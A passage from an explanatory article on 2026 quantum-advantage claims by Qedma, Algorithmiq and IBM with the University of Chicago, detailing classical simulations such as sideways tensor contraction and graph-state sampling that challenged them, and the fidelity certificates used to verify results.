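The main physical conclusion depends on it too. On qubits with two neighbors, where the oscillation is clearest, its amplitude at 74 qubits was 0.008 ± 0.001. The team fitted a curve to the amplitudes at all five system sizes and found that the oscillation levels off at about 0.0096 in a very large magnet. The exact simulations alone could not rule out that it falls to zero. Leviatan and colleagues limit the conclusion to long, narrow strips of the lattice, and they chose the shape of the curve partly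 because it matched a separately measured length scale.

The best evidence for the extrapolation comes from a 28-qubit magnet, for which the team could compute exact values for all 30 cycles. The remaining errors were smaller than the statistical uncertainty of a few thousandths. The extrapolation also doesn't have to recover much lost signal. By the team's figures for one central qubit, roughly 60% of the signal remains at cycle 30. The team also measured the 51-qubit magnet at cycles 20 and 30 with 1.5 and 2.5 times the natural noise, and found no sign that a single decay rate fit the results poorly.

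The comparison with PEC on 51 qubits confirms the overall level of the magnetization more than it confirms the oscillation. The two methods agreed over the first 16 cycles, but from cycle 9 onward the PEC values had uncertainties of 0.014 to 0.021, while the oscillation is only about 0.010 in the team's fitted curve for a magnet of this size.

The same is true of the partial repeat on Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines, which Ivezic calls "especially compelling". It covered cycles 16, 17 and 19 of the 51-qubit magnet, with uncertainties of 0.008 or 0.009. Three points with uncertainties that large can't establish an oscillation of 0.010, but they make it unlikely that a quirk of IBM's hardware set the overall level, because trapped ions have different noise.

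The Quantinuum runs also used extrapolation, but raised the noise by a simpler method called folding, in which the machine runs an operation, undoes it and runs it again. When the team tried a version of folding on IBM's processor, two estimates came out consistently lower than the main results. Leviatan and colleagues rejected them, pointing out that at 35 qubits they were further from the exact values than the main results were. But a 51-qubit magnet may not behave like a 35-qubit one, and agreement between methods is weaker evidence when researchers can set aside the methods that disagree. The 28-qubit test is a better reason to prefer the main method.

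A steady error in the extrapolation would shift the whole magnetization curve without creating an oscillation. An error could produce a false oscillation only if it rose and fell every four or five cycles. The evidence is therefore stronger for the oscillation's existence than for its exact size, which the claim about very large magnets depends on.

### The classical runs on Fugaku

Researchers at Japan's RIKEN institute simulated the 51-qubit magnet on Fugaku, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Their program described the magnetization as a sum of Pauli strings, the patterns of bit flips and sign flips that also appear in the analysis of Quantum Echoes, and discarded strings that seemed unimportant. Two runs with different rules for discarding strings kept about a trillion each, on 12,888 of Fugaku's nodes. The runs diverged after about seven cycles, and around cycle 15 both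 had a peak where the quantum data had a trough.

A tensor network program lasted longer. Its two largest runs agreed with each other and with the quantum computer for about 12 cycles. The simulated magnetization then drifted upward, past the level theory predicts for the intermediate state.

IBM (2026) emphasized in its press release with Qedma that the classical methods gave no consistent answer while the quantum results stayed consistent. The conflict between the two Fugaku runs proves only that at least one of them was wrong. A better argument comes from the 21-qubit magnet, for which the program could keep every string. There, it had to keep 10 to 20% of them to get the oscillation right. The same share at 51 qubits would be around 10³⁰ strings. This explains why the program failed and suggests that the missing strings produce the oscillation.

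Leviatan and colleagues also argue that the classical methods fail for independent reasons, since one is limited by entanglement and another by the spread of Pauli strings. But Schuster and Elben group Pauli-string programs with some tensor network methods because both keep mainly local information, or patterns that involve few qubits. Such methods could share an error even if their results agreed, and a method that keeps different information might succeed where they all fail. Schuster and Elben propose to measure how much a result depends on nonlocal information by inserting random errors into the quantum circuit and recording how much the answer changes.

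A better classical method can also replace one that fails to converge. In 2026, the company Q-CTRL used an IBM processor to simulate a chain of interacting electrons in under three minutes and claimed to be 3,000 times faster than a classical program, which ran for more than 160 hours and didn't converge in the last part of the simulation. In June, *Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi–Hubbard Quench Dynamics* (2026) used the symmetries of the problem and graphics processors to cut the quantum computer's speed advantage to a factor of about 36. In August, Ouyang, Chi and Chan (2026), in *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation…'*, reproduced all 7,260 measured curves faster and more accurately than the quantum computer, with modest computing power.

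A chain is easier to simulate than Qedma's lattice. A closer precedent is Knap, Dreyer and Foss-Feig (2025), who used a Quantinuum machine to study a similar magnet in a regime they considered very hard to simulate. Leviatan and colleagues say a classical heuristic later reproduced the data by rescaling an inaccurate simulation with a factor learned from smaller magnets. They tried this heuristic on their own problem, and some of the rescaled 51-qubit curves looked like the quantum results. They gave this resemblance no weight because the curves kept changing as the simulation grew and the same correction failed at 74 qubits.

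No known paper has reproduced Qedma's late cycles classically since the July announcement. Pineda-Jiménez and Collura (2026), in *Pauli propagation in adaptive local frames*, wrote in November that Pauli-string results for this kind of experiment still depend on which strings the program discards. Their improved method adjusts the description of each qubit as the simulation runs. It needs up to seven times fewer strings on a two-dimensional lattice, which is a small saving for a problem that may need 10³⁰ strings.

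### Algorithmiq's echo on 56 qubits

Algorithmiq measured an operator Loschmidt echo (OLE), a relative of the quantity in Quantum Echoes. Between the forward and backward runs, the machine rotates some of the qubits by an angle δ instead of flipping them. It then measures a chosen quantity, in the main example whether an even or odd number of 12 particular qubits are 1, and compares the result with the starting value. Without the rotation, the echo is exactly 1. With it, the echo falls by an amount that depends on how the measured quantity has spread across the chip. For n qubits, the formula is

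S(δ) = (1/2ⁿ) × Tr[O(t) V† O(t) V],

where O(t) is the measured quantity after the circuit has spread it, V is the rotation, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The hardest circuits had six layers and 1,488 two-qubit gates. Barron and colleagues corrected for noise by global rescaling, which divides the echo measured with the rotation by the echo measured without it. If the machine gives 0.4 without the rotation, where the answer should be 1, and 0.26 with it, the corrected value is 0.26/0.4 = 0.65. The method is heuristic because it assumes that noise weakens both echoes by the same factor.

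The team tested this assumption on the hard circuit itself by changing the noise. It ran the circuit on one processor, on the same processor with slower gates, on a second processor, and with two kinds of deliberately added errors. The uncorrected echoes differed by up to a factor of two, but the corrected values were all within 0.03 of one another. The five settings, which IBM describes as "effectively five quantum computers", used two processors and the same correction.

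If noise weakens the rotated echo slightly less than the unrotated one, all five corrected values will be too high. Varying the noise can reveal this error, which should grow with the noise, but not the part already present at the lowest noise level. Suppose the corrected value rises by 0.03 each time the noise halves the signal. If the lowest noise level had already halved the signal twice, the corrected value there would be about 0.06 too high. For circuits of two to four layers, where the team knew the right answers, the corrected values were slightly too high.

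An error of 0.06 would matter in some comparisons and not in others. The Quantum Advantage Tracker lists results for earlier versions of the problem:

| Method | 49 qubits, 648 gates | 49 qubits, 1,296 gates | 70 qubits, 1,872 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computer, rescaled | 0.824 | 0.649–0.662 | 0.673 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.808 | 0.619 | 0.614 |
| Tensor network | 0.820–0.822 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.87–0.95 |

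On the two larger circuits, the tensor network result is too far from the quantum result for a rescaling error of 0.06 to explain the gap. The Monte Carlo result is close enough that, with such an error, it could be more accurate than the quantum result. The Monte Carlo program took about 25 minutes on an Apple M1 Max computer for the 1,296-gate circuit, while the quantum runs took about 70 minutes. On the smallest circuit, the quantum value is closer than the Monte Carlo value to the tensor network's, which gives some reason to trust the quantum value more.

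The 56-qubit study found a similar split. The team could adjust how strongly a few points in the circuit scattered the spreading information. When scattering was weak, a tensor network simulation converged and agreed with the quantum computer. When it was strong, a Monte Carlo program came close to the quantum result instead. At intermediate strengths, the classical methods disagreed with each other and with the quantum result. Barron and colleagues doubt the Monte Carlo program even where it matches their own values, because it leaves out some of the interference between Pauli strings. They conclude that the quantum estimate is the "most credible" of those they considered, but this ranking doesn't show how accurate it is.

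IBM (2026) went further in its press release with Algorithmiq by calling the result a demonstration of quantum advantage. According to the release, no classical method had given reliable results across the whole range of the problem in eight months on the tracker. Researchers could still use a different classical method for each part of the range, so the claim depends on the middle of the range, where no known paper has yet reported a converged classical result.

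Barron and colleagues also ran PEC, which gives a limit on the error if the team's description of the noise is accurate. They checked that description in several ways, including on a Clifford version of the circuit. For circuits of two and four layers, every PEC estimate matched the known answer within its limit. The four-layer runs had about 1,000 two-qubit gates and took about four hours for each angle. At six layers PEC would have needed too many runs, so the study gives no limit on the error in its hardest value. The team expects PEC to become feasible at six layers with modestly lower hardware error rates.

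Error detection could also help. In *Spacetime mitigation of logical errors* (2026), researchers discarded runs with detected errors and used PEC on the rest, which recovered the correct values in deeper circuits where PEC alone needed too many runs. *Benchmarking quantum simulation at scale* (Hartse, 2026) proposes another alternative to relying on agreement. Its benchmark uses the measured fidelity of simpler simulations to set a limit on the fidelity of ones that no classical computer can reproduce. Like IBM and Chicago's certificate, it depends on assumptions about the machine's errors.

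## Whether the July circuit was beyond classical computers

IBM and Chicago gave two arguments that no classical computer could reproduce the July line circuit. One was a theorem about how the difficulty of doped Clifford sampling grows with circuit size. The other was a series of tests in which the team ran leading simulation methods on easier versions of the circuit and extrapolated. The August simulation, by two researchers in Singapore and one at the chipmaker Nvidia, used a tensor network contraction that the tests had not included.

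### The theorem and its two conjectures

Martiel and colleagues prove that circuits of Hadamard gates, CZ gates and single-qubit phase rotations on a line can carry out any quantum computation, if the designer can choose each rotation's angle. Some of these circuits therefore have output probabilities that are #P-hard to compute, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. If an efficient classical program could sample exactly from every circuit in this family, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

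Experiments use random circuits, so the team also had to connect the hardest circuits to typical ones. Its proof uses a parameter θ that shifts all the rotation angles at once, gradually turning a circuit that looks random at θ = 0 into the hard one at θ = 1. The probability of a given output string is very nearly a polynomial in θ. If a program could compute this probability for most random circuits, someone could run it at many values of θ near 0, fit the polynomial, and use it to find the hard circuit's probability at θ = 1.

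Extrapolating this far magnifies errors. Even with a straight line, errors in the values at θ = 0 and θ = 0.01 can be 199 times as large by θ = 1. The polynomial in the proof has a degree that grows with the number of gates, and the magnification grows exponentially with the degree. The proof therefore covers only programs that compute probabilities almost exactly. An approximate sampler would yield much rougher estimates, accurate to within a small fraction of 2⁻ⁿ, the average probability of an n-bit string. To rule out such a sampler, Martiel and colleagues need two conjectures:

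1. For typical circuits in the family, estimating an output probability to within a small fraction of 2⁻ⁿ is also #P-hard.
2. The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

Computer scientists widely accept the second. The first is the unproved step, as it is for random circuit sampling. *The Power of Power-of-SWAP* (2026) describes the usual strategy for such arguments, which is to prove that the worst case is hard, conjecture that the average case is too, and then prove or conjecture that the output probabilities are spread over many strings. *Hardness and Complexity Transition of Noisy Random Circuit Sampling* (2026) also starts from a conjecture about average-case hardness and extends it to noisy circuits.

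The theory behind doped Clifford sampling is therefore about as strong as the theory behind RCS, but it fits the experiment less closely. The theorem averages over circuits in which every rotation angle is random. The July line circuit's 468 T gates all had the same angle and were placed only where the checks allowed.

Even a complete proof would not settle whether one particular circuit is hard for classical computers. "Efficient" here means that running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of qubits. Programs that take 2ⁿ and 2^(n/2) steps for n qubits are both inefficient, but for 70 qubits, at a billion steps per second, the first would run for about 37,000 years and the second for 34 seconds. The theorem rules out neither program, so IBM and Chicago needed separate evidence about the circuit they had run.

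### How the team estimated the difficulty

Many classical simulators work well only on circuits with little entanglement, and others only on circuits with few T gates. Doped Clifford circuits have a lot of entanglement and many T gates, so neither kind should work well on them. To test this, the team estimated how much computation each method would need to find the probability of one output string. These estimates are cautious because producing a sample usually takes several such calculations.

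A matrix product state, the standard tool for circuits with little entanglement, stores the quantum state as a chain of arrays with links between them. Each additional bit of entanglement across a link doubles the link's size. In the July line circuit, the size doubled every two layers, so the team could simulate 24 layers on a laptop with links of size 2¹², or 4,096. The full circuit would probably need links of size 2³⁰. A single array between two such links would take about 18 million terabytes.

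Simulators often shrink the links by discarding the smallest terms in the state. This works well for many random circuits, in which a few terms are much larger than the rest. In a highly entangled Clifford state all the terms are the same size, so a program that keeps a third of them gets a fidelity of at most a third. The T gates made the terms less equal, but the team found that discarding terms still reduced the fidelity quickly.

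Programs that break T gates into sums of Clifford operations have the opposite weakness. They can handle any amount of entanglement, but their running time grows exponentially with the number of T gates. The best one the team tried could simulate the 70-qubit circuit with up to 70 T gates, and each additional gate increased the time by about 25%. At that rate, 468 T gates would take about 10³⁹ times as long as 70. Even at the slowest growth theorists think possible, the factor would be about 10²⁷.

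The team also tried a hybrid of the two approaches, which absorbs T gates into a changing Clifford description. The first 70 needed almost no extra computation, but after that the links grew by about a third with each gate. Methods that take advantage of noise did no better. To match a fidelity of 0.32, they would have to simulate gates that fail about 0.05% of the time, and the published simulations that the team cites had only handled error rates of 6% or more. Replacing a T gate with an S gate, which is easy to simulate, multiplies the fidelity by about 0.85. Seven replacements lower it to 0.33 and leave 461 T gates to simulate.

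Finally, the team used cotengra, a program that searches for efficient orders for contracting a tensor network. The best order it found for the July line circuit needed an array of 2⁴³ entries, or about 70 terabytes, but it missed a much better one. Most of the other estimates may well be right for the methods they describe, but how hard a circuit is to simulate depends on the easiest method available.

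### Contracting across the line of qubits

A CZ gate reverses the sign of an amplitude when both of its qubits are 1. In other words, it leaves the second qubit alone if the first is 0 and applies a sign reversal to it if the first is 1. A simulator can therefore replace the gate with two small arrays, one on each qubit, joined by a link that carries one bit. It then multiplies each single-qubit gate into a neighboring array. T gates change the numbers in these arrays but don't add links.

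The result is a grid. This one is for a circuit with six qubits and eight layers of CZ gates, where each "o" is an array, each horizontal line follows a qubit through time, and each vertical line is the link from a CZ gate:

```
layer      1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
qubit 1  ------o-------o-------o-------o--
               |       |       |       |
qubit 2  --o---o---o---o---o---o---o---o--
           |       |       |       |
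qubit 3  --o---o---o---o---o---o---o---o--
               |       |       |       |
qubit 4  --o---o---o---o---o---o---o---o--
           |       |       |       |
qubit 5  --o---o---o---o---o---o---o---o--
               |       |       |       |
qubit 6  ------o-------o-------o-------o--
```

The most direct simulation moves from left to right, forward in time. Six horizontal lines run between any two layers, so the program stores 2⁶ = 64 numbers, one for each string of six bits. Manabe and colleagues instead simulate the circuit from top to bottom. Neighboring qubits interact only in every other layer, so only four vertical links connect them. The program stores 2⁴ = 16 numbers, one for each sequence of bits that the four links could carry. Adding qubits at the bottom makes the calculation longer, but the program still stores 16 numbers.

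In the middle of a row, adding one small array at a time would sometimes leave the program with five open links instead of four, doubling the memory it needs. Manabe and colleagues avoid this by first combining an array that has a downward link with the next array, which has an upward link.

The July line circuit had 70 qubits and 70 layers. A cut between two layers crosses 70 horizontal lines, while a cut between two neighboring qubits crosses only 35 links. The largest array therefore has 2³⁵ entries and takes up about 275 gigabytes. The exponent is half the circuit's depth, and the array would be the same size with no T gates. The running time is proportional to the number of qubits times the depth times 2^(depth/2), so the method still takes exponential time for circuits whose depth grows with their width. It does not conflict with the theorem or either conjecture.

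The array in IBM and Chicago's estimate was 256 times as large, although the two teams may have counted memory slightly differently. Manabe and colleagues proved that every contraction order for this grid requires an array of size at least 2³⁵, unless the program splits the calculation into many separate pieces. When they ran cotengra themselves on shallower circuits, it sometimes found an order that took slightly less computation than theirs, but at 70 layers its results were much worse. The number of possible orders is enormous, and cotengra's general search failed to find the regular one based on the circuit's layout.

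The failure of the July claim is harder to excuse because contracting a circuit sideways was already a standard technique. Manabe and colleagues cite an example from 2009. The press release, reprinted in The Quantum Insider's *IBM and University of Chicago Demonstrate Verified Logical Quantum Computation* (2026), described the computation as "beyond the reach of leading classical simulation methods". Tensor network contraction was one of those methods, and the team had tested it with good general-purpose software but without using the geometry of its own circuit.

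### Computing probabilities and producing samples

The July circuit's largest array was too big for one graphics processor but fitted across eight. Manabe and colleagues divided the 2,051 published strings among 32 computers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. After a slower first calculation, each computer took about 32 seconds per string. The last computer finished after 37.3 minutes, and the whole run used about 159 processor-hours. A single 16-gigabyte gaming card was enough for a version of the circuit with 60 layers.

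IBM's quantum computer had produced the strings in 16.1 minutes, but the two times are for different tasks. The quantum computer generated new strings without calculating any probabilities, while the classical computers calculated probabilities for strings they had been given. A fair comparison of speed requires the classical computers to generate their own strings.

Each run of the contraction can leave eight of the 70 output bits open and return the amplitudes of all 256 possible completions with little extra computation. To generate a sample, the program picks the first 62 bits at random, computes the 256 amplitudes, and chooses one completion according to its probability. The only error comes from treating all 62-bit beginnings as equally likely. Their probabilities are fairly similar because each is a sum over 256 strings. Manabe and colleagues estimate that the total variation distance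 between the resulting distribution and the ideal one is about 0.025, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different.

One contraction therefore gives one nearly perfect sample, and making 2,051 samples this way would take about as long as the August run. But the quantum computer's samples had a fidelity of only 0.284. Under the accounting that Google used in 2019, a classical computer can match that by making 28.4% of its samples correctly and filling in the rest with random strings, which takes 583 contractions.

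| Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Produce 2,051 samples | IBM quantum processor | 16.1 minutes |
| Compute the probabilities of those samples | 256 H100 processors | 37.3 minutes |
| Produce samples of fidelity 0.284 (projected) | 256 H100 processors | 10.6 minutes |
| Produce samples of fidelity 0.284 (projected) | 8 H100 processors | 5.2 hours |

The last two rows are projections, since Manabe and colleagues did not generate a set of samples. They are fairly safe because the August run completed 2,051 contractions of exactly the kind required. The choice of fidelity matters little, since matching 0.35 instead of 0.284 would take 718 contractions, or about 13 minutes on the same hardware.

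By these figures, about 170 H100s would match the quantum computer's speed. Whether that counts as "comparable resources" is debatable, and someone with only eight H100s could reasonably say that the quantum computer was 19 times faster. But 170 is not many by the standards of this field. *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2024), which Feng Pan of the August team co-wrote, used 1,432 graphics processors to simulate Google's 2019 experiment. Jay Gambetta had described the July calculation as "beyond the practical reach of classical computers", but it is not, because one computer with eight processors can finish it in an afternoon.

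### Support for the fidelity certificate

The calculation that refuted the hardness claim also provided the best test so far of IBM and Chicago's fidelity certificate. The team's own tests had used at most 75 T gates. Manabe and colleagues had exact probabilities for all 2,051 strings, so they could score the hard circuit's output directly.

They used a logarithmic form of XEB, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves:

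F = γ + n ln 2 + mean[ln p(xᵢ)],

where n is the number of qubits and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For a large random circuit, random guesses score 0 on average and perfect samples score 1, as in the linear version. A few very likely strings have less influence on the result because the logarithm reduces their weight.

The score was 0.350 (95% interval 0.298 to 0.403), which is 13 standard errors above zero, so the machine was clearly doing something close to the intended computation with all 468 T gates in place. This is strong evidence against the most worrying possibility for the certificate, that noise barely affects the Clifford circuit but ruins the hard one. If that had happened, the score would have been close to zero.

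The whole interval also lies above the certified bound of 0.284, but readout errors tend to make XEB higher than direct fidelity estimation, by about 0.06 in the team's test with 75 T gates. If the same gap applies here, a score of 0.350 corresponds to a directly measured fidelity of about 0.29, only just above the bound. The standard error of 0.027 is also too large to confirm that the T gates reduced the fidelity by at most 0.013. Manabe and colleagues claim only that the two numbers are "numerically compatible".

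The test is still valuable because it was independent. The certificate came from measurements of a different circuit, whereas the score came from the hard circuit's own output and calculations by people outside the project. IBM and Chicago published the strings before anyone could compute their probabilities, so they could not have adjusted the samples to fit. The revised paper by Martiel and colleagues includes the result as an independent validation of the original experiment.

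This success is evidence for the method beyond the one circuit. If the certificate was sound when someone could finally check it, there is more reason to trust the same kind of certificate for a similar circuit that nobody can simulate. A claim about classical difficulty doesn't gain support this way, because a failed attack on one circuit doesn't rule out a better attack on the next.

### From a line to a ring

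IBM had written in July that announcing quantum advantage "does not close the case". After the August simulation, IBM and Chicago redesigned the experiment to block the sideways contraction. Manabe and colleagues had analyzed three ways to do this:

- **More layers.** Each pair of extra layers doubles the array. At about 86 layers it would fill the combined memory of 1,024 H100s, but every layer also adds errors to the quantum computation.
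- **Different two-qubit gates.** Some gates, including the kind Google used in 2019, need links with four possible values instead of two. This would raise the largest array for the July layout from 2³⁵ entries to 2⁶⁹. However, a general gate of this kind isn't a Clifford gate, so IBM and Chicago's checks would no longer work in their present form. A suitable Clifford gate might need several of the chip's native gates.
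- **A ring.** Connecting the last qubit to the first needs only one additional CZ gate in every other layer.

IBM and Chicago chose the ring. In the six-qubit grid, this adds vertical links between qubit 6 and qubit 1, turning the flat grid into a cylinder. A top-to-bottom contraction relies on the first qubit having neighbors on only one side. On a ring, any group of adjacent qubits has two edges, and the program must track the links across both. In the six-qubit example, the program would have eight open links instead of four, which is worse than the six horizontal lines it would cut by going forward in time.

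For a ring of 70 qubits and 70 layers, the largest array grows from 2³⁵ entries to 2⁷⁰. A program can avoid storing such an array by fixing the bits on the links that close the ring. This turns the ring back into a line, so the program can use the original contraction, but it has to repeat the calculation for all 2³⁵ combinations of those bits and add up the results. Memory use returns to its earlier level, while computation grows by a factor of about 34 billion.

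The ring circuit that IBM and Chicago ran had 64 qubits and 73 layers. Closing the ring added fewer than 40 of the circuit's 2,336 gates, and the team chose qubits that already formed a loop on the chip. Manabe and colleagues estimated that computing a single output probability would now take about 10²⁶ operations, or at least 1,500 years at the speed they assumed for 1,024 H100 GPUs working together. They concluded that the new circuit was beyond the practical reach of the exact tensor network methods they considered.

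The ring therefore specifically countered the August attack, and the analysis behind it was correct within its scope. But the ring gave no protection against methods that work differently, and in November Qiu and colleagues reported sampling the ring circuit. Martiel and colleagues had again tested the known alternatives and extrapolated from the results, although they acknowledged that better algorithms might be faster.

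Manabe, Gu and Pan are co-authors of the revised paper. They had just beaten IBM and Chicago's first circuit, and their help probably made the second one harder to simulate. But they were no longer outside critics when they judged the ring to be out of reach. Anyone can check their estimate for the sideways contraction, since it depends only on counting links, but an independent test of the ring's difficulty had to come from other researchers.

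## Whether error checks make the circuits easier to simulate

The ring circuit's entry on the Quantum Advantage Tracker dates from 11 September 2026. On 22 September another contributor, K. Renaud, opened a challenge to it and computed the exact probabilities of the strings that IBM's machine had produced. Like the August calculation for the line circuit, this scored existing samples and did not generate new ones. In November, Qiu and colleagues adapted Renaud's program to generate samples. They also sampled the undoped circuit from an IBM experiment in April. That experiment put no T gates inside the circuit and instead measured a 70-qubit Clifford state in a non-Clifford basis.

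Their paper also suggests why the ring circuit was vulnerable. IBM and Chicago could insert T gates only where they would not affect the checks. Nearly all of them ended up late in the circuit, where they add little to the work of simulating it. If every circuit of this kind had the same problem, the checks that make the fidelity measurable would also limit how hard the circuits could be to simulate.

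### Results on eight graphics processors

The classical runs used a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors.

| | Undoped, quantum | Undoped, classical | Ring, quantum | Ring, classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,726 | 3,452 in two batches | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Fidelity | 0.37 | Exact, apart from rounding | At least 0.349 | At least 0.908 |
| XEB score | 0.466 | 1.025 | 0.390 | 1.009 |
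| Time in seconds | 1,950 | 1,265 for the first batch | 870 | 864 |

A perfect sampler should score about 1 on XEB. The two undoped batches scored 1.096 and 0.953, each with a standard error of about 0.035. The first score is 2.7 standard errors above 1, and a perfect sampler would score that high in fewer than one in a hundred batches. However, the combined score is consistent with 1, the method has a mathematical proof, and the program agreed with direct simulations of smaller graphs.

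The two classical times were measured differently. The time for the undoped circuit runs from the submission of the job until all the logs came back, and includes calculating the ideal probability of every sample. The time for the ring circuit runs from the start of the slowest process to its last written sample. It excludes time in the job queue, 86 seconds per processor for audits, and about four processor-hours for scoring. The comparison with IBM's 870 seconds is still reasonable, because the audits and scoring only test the samples, and IBM's figure also excludes the Clifford runs used for its certificate. Qiu and colleagues call the two ring times equal within the uncertainty.

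The classical samples were also much better than necessary. Under Google's 2019 accounting, 485 good samples would have been enough to match a fidelity of 0.349, and the same server could produce them in about five minutes. The Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Benchmarking quantum advantage* page defines advantage as doing a task more efficiently, more cheaply or more accurately than known classical methods, and neither experiment now leads in speed or accuracy.

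### Coin flips for half of the undoped circuit

IBM's researchers had estimated that known methods would take up to 10²⁵ seconds on the undoped circuit. The estimates were so high partly because the state is maximally entangled, which defeats programs that store a state as a chain of small arrays. Qiu and colleagues found that this entanglement makes sampling easier.

Any Clifford state can be turned into a graph state by applying Clifford gates to single qubits. A graph state is made by giving every qubit equal amplitudes on 0 and 1, then applying a CZ gate to each pair of qubits joined by an edge in a graph. For example, four qubits in a line have CZ gates joining 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. All 16 amplitudes of the resulting state have the same size, and an amplitude changes sign once for every edge whose two qubits are both 1.

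The qubits can be split into two halves, with 1 and 3 in one and 2 and 4 in the other. If qubit 1 or 3 has the value 1, it reverses the sign of the 1 amplitude on each of its neighbors, and two reversals cancel. In the table, "+" means a qubit's two amplitudes have the same sign, and "−" means they have opposite signs.

| Qubits 1 and 3 | Qubit 2 | Qubit 4 | Probability of the row if qubits 2 and 4 both give 0 |
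|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | + | + | 0.729 |
| 01 | − | − | 0.021 |
| 10 | − | + | 0.125 |
| 11 | + | − | 0.125 |

Before any measurement, the four rows are equally likely. Suppose the experimenters apply a T gate and a Hadamard gate to qubit 2 and then measure it. A "+" qubit gives 0 with probability 0.854, and a "−" qubit gives 0 with probability 0.146. Since "+" and "−" are equally common, the result is 0 exactly half the time. This is true in any other measurement basis too, because "+" and "−" are perfectly distinguishable states and their probabilities of giving 0 always add up to 1. Qubit 4 behaves the same way. The two results are also independent, because all four combinations of "+" and "−" are equally common. A program can therefore choose these two bits by flipping fair coins.

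If both flips give 0, the program multiplies each row's amplitude by the amplitudes for getting 0 from its two signs. For the first row, the squared result is 0.854 × 0.854, or 0.729. Qubits 1 and 3 are then in a known state with four amplitudes. The program applies any rotations that come before their measurement and draws the last two bits. This produces an exact four-bit sample while storing four amplitudes instead of 16.

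The choice of split matters because the coin-flip method needs as many independent connections between the halves as there are qubits in each half. If qubits 1 and 2 were in one half and 3 and 4 in the other, only one CZ gate would join the halves, and the four settings of qubits 1 and 2 would leave the others in only two different states. The number of independent connections is called the cut rank, and it equals the entanglement between the halves in bits. About 29% of even splits of a large random graph have the full cut rank. Qiu and colleagues found such a split for the undoped circuit within four tries.

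For that circuit, the program sets 35 bits at random and calculates 2³⁵ amplitudes for the remaining 35. The amplitudes take up about 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H200s, so the server could work on four samples at once. The amount of computation depends on the number of qubits, but not on the number of layers or the choice of measurement basis. Ten more qubits would take 32 times as much memory. Qiu and colleagues expect undoped circuits to become impractical to simulate on clusters of graphics processors between 80 and 90 qubits, so a larger version of this experiment could still be hard to simulate.

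On 2 November a tracker contributor who posts as "chayworks" also reported exact samples of the undoped circuit from ordinary processors, though the run took longer. Nelson, Rajakumar and colleagues had already given an efficient way to sample related circuits in *Polynomial-Time Classical Simulation of Noisy Quantum Circuits with Naturally Fault-Tolerant Gates*. Their algorithm works on noisy Clifford circuits measured in any basis, but only those with few layers, and the undoped circuit had 70.

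### Turning T gates into extra qubits

The coin-flip method fails for the ring circuit because the T gates are inside the circuit. To handle them, Renaud's program replaces each T gate with an extra qubit that starts at 0 and a controlled-NOT gate that copies the data qubit's bit onto it. The program later adds the contributions from the extra qubit's two possible values, multiplying the contribution from 1 by e^(iπ/4), which has the same effect as the T gate.

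Everything before the final sums is now Clifford. The 64 data qubits and 314 extra qubits form one graph state of 378 qubits, and each amplitude of the original circuit is a sum over the 2³¹⁴ possible settings of the extra qubits. These are too many to add one by one, so the program processes one qubit at a time and keeps a table of partial sums. If the processed qubits have a cut rank of r with the rest, the table needs 2^r entries. The largest r reached is called the width of the order in which the program processes the qubits, and a good order keeps it small.

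The best order Renaud found has a width of 36. Qiu and colleagues halved the memory by rewriting the program to update its table in place. They also split each calculation into four parts, which reduced the width to 34, small enough for each processor to hold its own table.

IBM and Chicago had considered this kind of method but overestimated how much computation it would take, as they had with the line circuit. Martiel and colleagues cite a version whose running time grows as 2^(2r), and they found no even split of the ring circuit's graph state with a cut rank below 27, which suggested at least 2⁵⁴ steps. Renaud's order has a larger width, but the work at each step grows only as 2^r, so the exponent is 36 instead of 54.

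The program generates each sample using the shortcut Manabe and colleagues proposed in August, but leaves 20 output bits open instead of 8. It picks the first 44 bits at random and computes the amplitudes of all 2²⁰ completions, which takes about five seconds on one processor. By the August paper's formula, the distance from the ideal distribution is 1/√(2π × 2^k) for k open bits, so it falls from 0.025 with 8 open bits to 0.0004 with 20.

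### A certificate for the classical samples

Qiu and colleagues also wanted a guarantee comparable to IBM and Chicago's. A classical sampler doesn't prepare a quantum state, so its fidelity of 0.908 refers to a hypothetical state that, when measured, would give the same distribution as the program's output. Fidelity is defined differently for the hardware, but both values limit how far the samples can be from ideal ones.

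Before the run, the team selected 64 of the 1,389 samples to audit, so it could not pick ones that had turned out well. For each audit, it recalculated all 2²⁰ amplitudes at higher precision and measured their overlap with the amplitudes the sampler had used. The average overlap over all possible 44-bit beginnings is the square root of the fidelity.

Even 64 perfect audits would have left some doubt about the unaudited samples. If the true average shortfall in overlap were u, the chance of 64 perfect results would be at most (1 − u)⁶⁴. This falls to 5% when u is 0.046, so the square root of the fidelity could be as low as 0.954 and the fidelity as low as 0.911. The measured shortfall averaged 0.00019, which reduces this lower bound on the fidelity slightly, to 0.908. The true fidelity is probably much closer to 1, and more audits would have raised the bound.

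The audits also gave an average distance of 0.00039 from the ideal distribution, almost exactly what the August formula predicts. Because the number of audits was limited, the upper bound on the distance is 0.048 at 95% confidence. Qiu and colleagues chose this second analysis after the run, so they don't offer it as a replacement for the first.

The audits used the same graph and program as the sampler, so a mistake in either could affect both calculations and go unnoticed. This is unlikely, because the quantum computer's own samples scored 0.390 with Renaud's probabilities. They would have scored about zero if the program had been simulating the wrong circuit.

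The score of 0.390 is also a rough test of IBM and Chicago's certificate. It is compatible with the certified bound of 0.349 but can't confirm it, because the score has a standard error of 0.034 and XEB tends to be higher than directly measured fidelity, as it was for the undoped circuit (0.466 compared with 0.37).

### How checks push T gates toward the end

Traced backward from its final measurement, a check spreads to more qubits at each layer, and on each qubit it reaches it acts as a flip, a sign reversal or both. In a random circuit, there are three cases for whether a T gate can go in a given place:

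- **No check acts there.** A T gate is always allowed.
- **All the checks that act there do so in the same way.** A T gate is allowed if that way is a sign reversal, which happens a third of the time.
- **Two checks act there in different ways.** At least one of them includes a flip, so a T gate is never allowed.

Far from the end of the circuit, the last case is by far the most common. Qiu and colleagues counted the allowed places after CZ gates in the July line circuit, whose checks are public:

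| Layers | Places considered | Allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
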